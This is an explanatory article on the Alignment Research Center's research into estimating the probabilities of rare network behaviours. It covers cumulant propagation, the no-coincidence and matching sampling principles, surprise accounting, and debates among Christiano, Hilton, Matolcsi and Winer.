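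Independence matters even more when a rare event needs several things to happen together. ARC gives the example of a catastrophe detector that responds only if three conditions all hold, each true for one input in a million. If they are independent, the chance of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Measuring that directly would take about 10¹⁸ sampled inputs, while about 3 million are enough to measure the three conditions separately.

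Now suppose that one input in a billion makes all three conditions true. Each condition becomes only 0.1 percent more common, and the correlation between any two is about 0.001, but the catastrophe is now a billion times as likely as estimated. Measuring the conditions separately on a few million inputs would not reveal the problem. If the conditions ruled one another out, the true chance would be zero and the estimate would be too high.

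### Rare events in real networks

For random networks, cumulant propagation estimates the probabilities of rare events more accurately than sampling does. Wu and colleagues estimated how often a neuron's input exceeds 3 in networks with four hidden layers of width 256. They used K = 3, which takes about as much compute as running the network on 5,695 inputs. With that much compute, sampling is worse than guessing zero once the probability is below 1 in 5,695. Cumulant propagation had a relative error of under 30 percent for probabilities 100 times lower.

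They also fitted a Gaussian to each neuron's input, using a mean and variance measured by sampling. This did worse, mostly because it left out the third and higher cumulants. So even with independent weights, higher cumulants that hardly affect an average can matter a great deal for rare events.

Estimation has been harder for trained networks. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) described experiments on language models with one to four layers and roughly a million weights. The task was to estimate how often a model would rank a particular word first, when the true rate was between one in 100,000 and one in a billion inputs. A Gaussian fitted to the model's output scores did not capture the rare high scores.

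The best method that used the model's internals split each final hidden vector into two uncorrelated pieces, treated the pieces as independent, and combined every first piece with every second piece. It beat both the Gaussian fit and plain sampling, so assuming independence was useful even in a trained network. But importance sampling, which draws inputs that make the rare event more likely and then corrects for doing so, worked better than all three.

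### When the low orders miss what training added

An estimate that tracks every covariance can still fail if the readout aligns with the terms the estimate drops. Suppose there are n of the earlier ReLU neurons, whose covariance is c/4 + c²/(4π), with n independent inputs and a readout with equal positive weights of 1/√n. A network trained to output the length of its input would learn roughly this readout.

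The c/4 terms still have random signs, so they nearly cancel. But the dropped terms depend on c², which is never negative, so they add up. They contribute about 0.08 to a true variance of 0.42, so covariance propagation gives 0.34, which is about 19 percent too low at any layer width. If the readout had random signs, the dropped terms would change the variance by only about 0.2 percent at a width of 256, and by less in wider layers.

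ARC has studied a more general version of this problem, in a network with one very wide hidden layer. The first layer's weights are random and the second layer's are trained. ARC doesn't expect cumulant propagation to work here, because the trained weights can combine the hidden neurons so that high-order cumulants are larger than low-order ones.

For example, suppose the second layer learns to compute the product of four inputs, x₁x₂x₃x₄, which a wide enough hidden layer can approximate closely. Over Gaussian inputs, this product has mean 0, variance 1 and third cumulant 0, the same as a standard Gaussian. But its fourth cumulant is 78 rather than 0, because the product is usually close to zero and occasionally very large. If a ReLU follows, the average output is about 0.20, while a Gaussian with the same mean and variance would give 0.40.

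Covariance propagation would get even the variance wrong. Between different neurons, it keeps only the covariance that comes from the linear part of their responses, and this product has no linear part. With enough hidden neurons, its estimates of the variance and the average output would both be close to zero. The first-layer weights are still independent random numbers, so the failure comes entirely from how the trained second layer combines them. In 2025, ARC reported substantial progress on this case, but not a full solution, using an approach that gives the estimator extra information about the trained layer.

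### Training a network on the estimates

Wu and colleagues also tested whether cumulant propagation could replace sampling during training. They trained student networks of width 8 to imitate a random teacher of width 16. All the networks had four hidden layers. They trained one student by ordinary stochastic gradient descent, with 36 random inputs per step, and the other by gradient descent on a loss estimated by covariance propagation, with about the same compute per step.

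Both students learned, but the one trained on the estimates learned slightly less efficiently. Wu and colleagues suggest that this may be because their method has good guarantees only for random networks, and the student stops being random as it trains. Another possible cause they mention is that sampling errors differ at each step and partly average out over 256 steps, whereas the errors of cumulant propagation are systematic and can push the student the same way each time.

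The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, and the networks were tiny. The method still worked on partly trained weights, which is mildly encouraging, but a student that learns to match a random teacher may never develop the kind of structure that causes the largest errors.

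## Can an explanation be amended to include the correlations?

In principle, we can amend an explanation to include correlations it missed, but nobody has yet shown how to do this for a trained network of any complexity. ARC expects it to be possible because it believes that every failure of the presumption of independence has a reason, which someone could add to the explanation. The main uncertainties are how long these reasons are and how hard they are to find.

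### The no-coincidence principle

Every prime above 2 leaves a remainder of 1 or 3 when divided by 4. Below 1,000, 87 primes leave 3 and 80 leave 1, though a natural default is that the two remainders are equally common. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* mentions this pattern, called Chebyshev's bias, as a surprising fact that has a reason. Roughly, the remainders are equally common in a count that also includes the squares of primes, with each square counted as half a prime. The square of an odd prime always leaves 1, so more of the primes themselves must leave 3. This predicts that 3 leads by about 5 below 1,000, and the actual lead is 7.

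The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed the no-coincidence principle, which holds that every apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason, though not necessarily a proof. In the earlier readout example, the coincidence is the unexpectedly high variance, and the reason is that the readout aligns with the direction in which the neurons vary most.

ARC has stated a precise version for reversible circuits, which turn every possible string of bits into a different string. Take a circuit with 3n input bits and 3n output bits, and suppose it never turns an input ending in n zeros into an output ending in n zeros. There are 2²ⁿ inputs of this kind. If the outputs were random, each would end in n zeros with probability 1/2ⁿ, so the chance that none of them do is about

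exp(−2ⁿ)

For n = 10, this is about 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵. Yet a circuit that flips every bit has the property for an obvious reason. ARC conjectures that a single fast algorithm can recognize such reasons. For every circuit with the property, some reasonably short string of advice should make the algorithm accept, while for 99 percent of random circuits, no advice should make it accept.

In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) propose a version of the conjecture for neural networks with random weights. The coincidence in their version is that no input in a chosen set produces an output with only negative entries. The default calculation requires nearly independent outputs for different inputs. They show that wide, deep random networks have this property if the activation function averages zero over Gaussian inputs, as tanh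 does and the ReLU does not. They don't claim the conjecture is true. If it is, that would be evidence that rare behaviour leaves detectable structure in a network. Inscrutable networks may be common if the conjecture is false.

### The matching sampling principle

A reason is of little use if it is too long to write down or takes too long to apply. ARC therefore has a second principle, the matching sampling principle, which sets limits on both. For every network architecture there should be an estimator, and for every setting of the weights there should be some advice, such that:

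- the advice is at most a constant number of times as long as the list of weights
- for a tolerance ε, the estimator takes about as long as running the network 1/ε² times
- its squared error is no larger than that of sampling 1/ε² inputs, on average over random questions about the network
- the estimate is mechanistic.

Averaging over questions matters because the advice could otherwise just contain the answer.

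ARC illustrates the idea with a circuit that has 100 input bits and outputs 1 on 49 percent of inputs, although the default estimate is 50 percent. Sampling about 10,000 inputs can detect the difference. If the difference arises because several gates share an input, the advice can identify that input. But it may be that only the first 10 bits matter, and the circuit happens to output 1 on 49 percent of their 1,024 combinations. The advice then needs to identify only those 10 bits, and the estimator can check the combinations itself. So ARC doesn't expect to find a reason for every detail. The advice describes the structure, and the estimator uses its computing time on the rest.

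Someone still has to find the advice. In the "train and explain" version of the principle, every training algorithm has a matching explaining algorithm, which receives the same random seed and takes at most a constant multiple of the training time. If it takes as long as training, the total time doubles, which ARC considers a small sacrifice to avoid a catastrophe.

### What the advice might contain

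One way to repair the estimate is to list the dropped terms that it should include. The Alignment Research Center suggests that advice could identify which of these terms matter in a trained network, and that the advice could be updated after every gradient step.

In the readout example, the advice could be the top eigenvector u and its extra variance of 0.8. The estimated variance of a readout r would then be

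1 + 0.8(r·u)²

which gives the correct 1.8 for the aligned readout and about 1 for a random one. This takes 10,001 numbers instead of 50 million covariances. It still gives 1 for the least variable readout, whose true variance is 0.2, until someone adds that direction too.

Listing terms one at a time is less promising. The layer's 10,000-by-10,000 matrix has 100 million weights, but the layer has 167 billion third-order cumulants, so advice with one entry per weight could list fewer than 0.1 percent of the cumulants. Listing terms therefore works only if a few terms or patterns matter.

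ARC has a more specific proposal for the network with a random first layer and a trained second layer. This network's output before the final activation function is approximately a polynomial in the inputs. The advice supplies the polynomial's coefficients in tables called tensors, one for each degree. When the second layer learns the product x₁x₂x₃x₄, the tensors contain only one distinct nonzero coefficient. An estimator could use it to calculate the variance and fourth cumulant that covariance propagation misses.

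These tensors fit within the length limit as long as the hidden layer has more neurons than the number of samples the estimator has to match. ARC believes an algorithm could learn them alongside gradient descent. But the estimator must then add up an infinite series of products of the tensors, which in 2025 ARC could do by brute force only if the hidden layer was enormous compared with the input.

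A more general repair is to describe a random process that could plausibly have produced the trained weights. For an untrained network, the process is a separate Gaussian draw for each weight. After one large gradient step, it might be a Gaussian matrix plus a spike. The estimator could treat the weights as a typical draw from this process, with independence assumed only for the random numbers inside the process.

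The process has to include any dependence between the spike and the noise. In the earlier example of two neighbouring layers, gradient descent computed the lower layer's change S from the upper layer's starting matrix R. A correct process would therefore draw R first and then calculate S from it.

### Structure and randomness

Wu and colleagues compare this approach to a method for studying sets of whole numbers, which Tao describes in *The dichotomy between structure and randomness, arithmetic progressions, and the primes*. Mathematicians first define what counts as structured and what counts as random for a given problem, then prove that anything that isn't random must correlate with something structured. By repeatedly removing such correlations, they can split an object into a structured part, sometimes a small error, and a part that is random enough to ignore.

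This resembles splitting W into S + R, except that the mathematicians prove that their remainder is random enough. What counts as random enough depends on the question. Tao gives the example of the whole numbers n for which the fractional part of αn² is below some limit, where α is an irrational number such as √2. Whether n is in this set is almost no guide to whether n + L is, for a fixed gap L. But n and n + L together do help to predict n + 2L, because

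n² − 2(n + L)² + (n + 2L)² = 2L²

The set is therefore random-like for questions about pairs but not about triples. For trained networks, nobody has a list of the possible kinds of structure that would support a similar theorem, and Wu and colleagues leave the idea to future work.

A structured process can also serve as a compressed description of the weights. ARC has considered reducing the whole problem to compression. If weights that nobody can compress always behave like random ones, the advice could be the compressed network. But ARC doubts that this works as stated, because a network might begin by applying to its own weights a one-way function, which is easy to compute but very hard to reverse. The output could have a simple structure even if no short description of the weights would let anyone recover them quickly. The advice would then have to describe that output.

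### Why ARC wants to watch training

Finished weights can hold structure that no efficient inspection reveals, so ARC wants to build the explanation while the network trains. Every gradient step makes a known change, and an explaining algorithm can record what that change depends on. In the two-layer example, it would record that S came from R, which someone with only the finished matrices would have to discover.

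ARC compares the plan to a proof by induction. The base case is random networks, and ARC has largely solved it for wide networks of moderate depth. The inductive step would be a rule for updating the advice after each gradient step, which ARC doesn't have yet.

A short record of training isn't enough by itself. Mike Winer of ARC gives the example of AlphaZero, a network that learned board games without human examples. The rules of the games, the training algorithm and a random seed describe its weights completely, but recovering the weights from this description takes as long as training did. Winer suggests the advice might be a series of programs, each longer and faster than the one before.

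David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC until January 2025, has pointed out that companies often build new models by training older ones further, so an explaining algorithm that started now would have missed the beginning of training. ARC might have to ask a company to train a new model from scratch.

### When the reason is bad luck

Sometimes the only explanation for a surprising output is that training selected the weights for it. Suppose a training algorithm draws a million random networks and keeps the one with the highest average output. That average will typically be about five standard deviations above the estimate, although the weights contain no pattern that explains the difference.

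An explaining algorithm that observed the search could record in the advice that this network is the most extreme of a million, and the estimator could correct for it. But the advice can't include a short proof of this. ARC accepts unverifiable advice because its guarantee is about average accuracy when the explaining algorithm actually ran during training. If the advice had to be verifiable, ARC would allow the estimator more time, by a factor equal to the length of the list of weights, but it doesn't expect that much extra time to be practical.

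This is reasonable for a developer who runs both algorithms. It is less useful to someone who receives a network and its explanation from another company, because they would have no quick way to detect a false claim about selection.

### Could anything show that the principle is wrong?

If every failed estimate counts as a sign of undiscovered structure, no single failure can refute the no-coincidence principle. The limits on length and computing time make the principle more testable, as does limiting which coincidences need a reason. A reply under *A computational no-coincidence principle* explains that it takes 10 bits to pick out one of 1,024 statements. If each has a 1 percent chance of being true, about 10 will be true by luck. A coincidence needs a reason only when it is too unlikely to be explained by the number of statements it was picked from.

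In the same discussion, one critic argued that most true statements about computations are arbitrary and have no shorter explanation than checking them. A defender replied that most of these statements aren't surprising enough for the principle to apply. ARC also reported, as supporting evidence, that small reversible circuits with the unlikely property had very obvious structure, and that a version of the principle for counting triangles in random graphs turned out to be true. However, ARC considered the triangle problem too simple to be informative, and the findings on small circuits may not hold for large ones.

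ARC suspects that nobody can prove the circuit conjecture even if it is true, because nobody can rule out that some circuit has the property by chance. Disproving it with an explicit counterexample is also hard because, as another commenter pointed out, a proof that every circuit in some family has the property could itself serve as the advice. So a disproof would probably have to show that counterexamples exist without identifying them. ARC has said that a disproof might lead it to change research direction.

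The matching sampling principle also allows the advice to grow as large as the network. ARC argues that this should be enough, because an object whose structure took much more space to describe than the object itself would be an outrageous coincidence. Copying the weights into the advice would achieve nothing, since the estimator already has them. The limit rules out listing correlations pair by pair, because a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix has 16.8 million weights but about 141 trillion pairs of weights. Advice of the permitted length could still be as hard to understand as the network, and ARC doesn't expect people to read it.

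### Charging for added correlations

With enough additions, an explanation could fit anything, so ARC proposed a way to charge for them, called surprise accounting. It measures surprise in bits, where one bit is the surprise of correctly calling a coin flip:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

ARC demonstrates this with an 8-input circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that outputs TRUE for all 256 input combinations. The last gate combines the results of a top half and a bottom half.

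| Explanation | Its own surprise | Remaining surprise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates in the two halves also follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| The AND and OR gates also follow a pattern | 23 | 0 | 23 |

An OR gate outputs TRUE for three-quarters of random inputs, so noticing the gate removes much of the surprise. The pattern of NOT gates gives the two halves a correlation of −0.125. Including this correlation in the explanation takes 15 bits and removes about 15.1 bits of surprise, so it is barely worthwhile. Given the last pattern, the bottom half is the exact opposite of the top half, so one of them is always TRUE.

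The same accounting would discourage people from explaining noise. A pattern copied from the signs of a million random weights matches those weights about 798 standard deviations better than chance. This removes about 460,000 bits of surprise, but recording the signs takes a million bits. A pattern calculated from another layer might take only a few bits to specify, so even a match of five standard deviations, which removes about 22 bits, could justify adding it to the explanation.

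These bit counts depend on the reference class, the set of circuits or networks we would have expected without the explanation. Counting one bit for the OR gate assumes that AND and OR were equally likely. If each gate could have been any of the 16 functions of two inputs, describing the same pattern gate by gate would take 32 bits instead of 23. When readers questioned the reference class in 2024, ARC acknowledged that its choice was somewhat arbitrary and that it had not solved the problem.

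For trained networks, how we treat correlations depends largely on the reference class. Every correlation that training creates adds bits of surprise if we expect independent weights, but many of them add few bits if we expect weights produced by gradient descent. We therefore can't use surprise accounting to decide whether to presume independence, because we have to make that choice before we can count the bits.

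### Matolcsi's objections and ARC's replies

Matolcsi argued in 2025 that some of a network's behaviour has no reason inside the network. GPT-2, an early language model, follows "Barack" with "Obama" because of events in the world, so an explanation has to include this as a brute fact about the data. But if we allow brute facts, it is hard to exclude "the model behaves well whenever we test it", and including that would defeat the explanation's purpose.

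Matolcsi also worried that an algorithm rewarded for good explanations could use up its budget before reaching anything that matters for safety. For example, a network might use the facts that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without connecting them, and the algorithm could use its whole budget rediscovering Newton's theory of gravity.

Jacob Hilton of ARC replied that the best case for the research was a more limited goal, a formal framework that people could convincingly apply to neural networks. He later agreed that any realistic safety application would have to deal with brute facts about data, but thought this would be easier once the framework existed.

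In 2026 Paul Christiano, who had returned to lead ARC, replied that its position had changed. ARC now wants to explain everything that follows from computation alone and take only facts about the data as given. It had once considered taking as given that a queen is worth nine pawns, but now expects to explain this. "The model always behaves well" would be a poor thing to take as given because it is about as complicated as the model itself, whereas a few weights are enough to represent the fact that "Obama" follows "Barack".

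Christiano also thinks the explaining algorithm no longer has to choose which behaviour to explain. A network with a trillion weights would get a single explanation, about as large as the network itself, covering all the structure it had learned. Answering a very specific question might require some extra advice, and the estimator would handle unstructured details by computing for longer.

This answers more clearly where explanation should stop, but it makes the task more ambitious, as Christiano acknowledges. ARC still has to choose which facts about the data to include. That choice affects the residual because many of the residual's correlations reflect the data. For example, the usefulness of the overlap between "December" and "Christmas" depends on how often the two words appear together, which the weights alone don't show.

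### What ARC has explained so far

In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) describes the research as two bets. The first is that all computational phenomena have good explanations, which he considers very likely. The second is that explaining a phenomenon is not much harder than finding it, which he puts at less than 50-50. He gives ARC about a 10 percent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete. Matolcsi had put the chance at close to zero.

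Christiano calls the current approach falsifiable and thinks that, if it is going to fail, ARC has a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months. This tests whether ARC can find explanations in practice, so failure would not show that the explanations don't exist.

There is no worked example yet. Winer wrote in 2026 that ARC didn't have "a single non-trivial problem of this type" that it fully understood, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag". Christiano also acknowledges that ARC can't yet explain even the simplest trained networks. AlgZoo is a collection of tiny networks, one with only 432 weights, trained on tasks such as finding the second-largest number in a list. Explaining them would be a major milestone for ARC.
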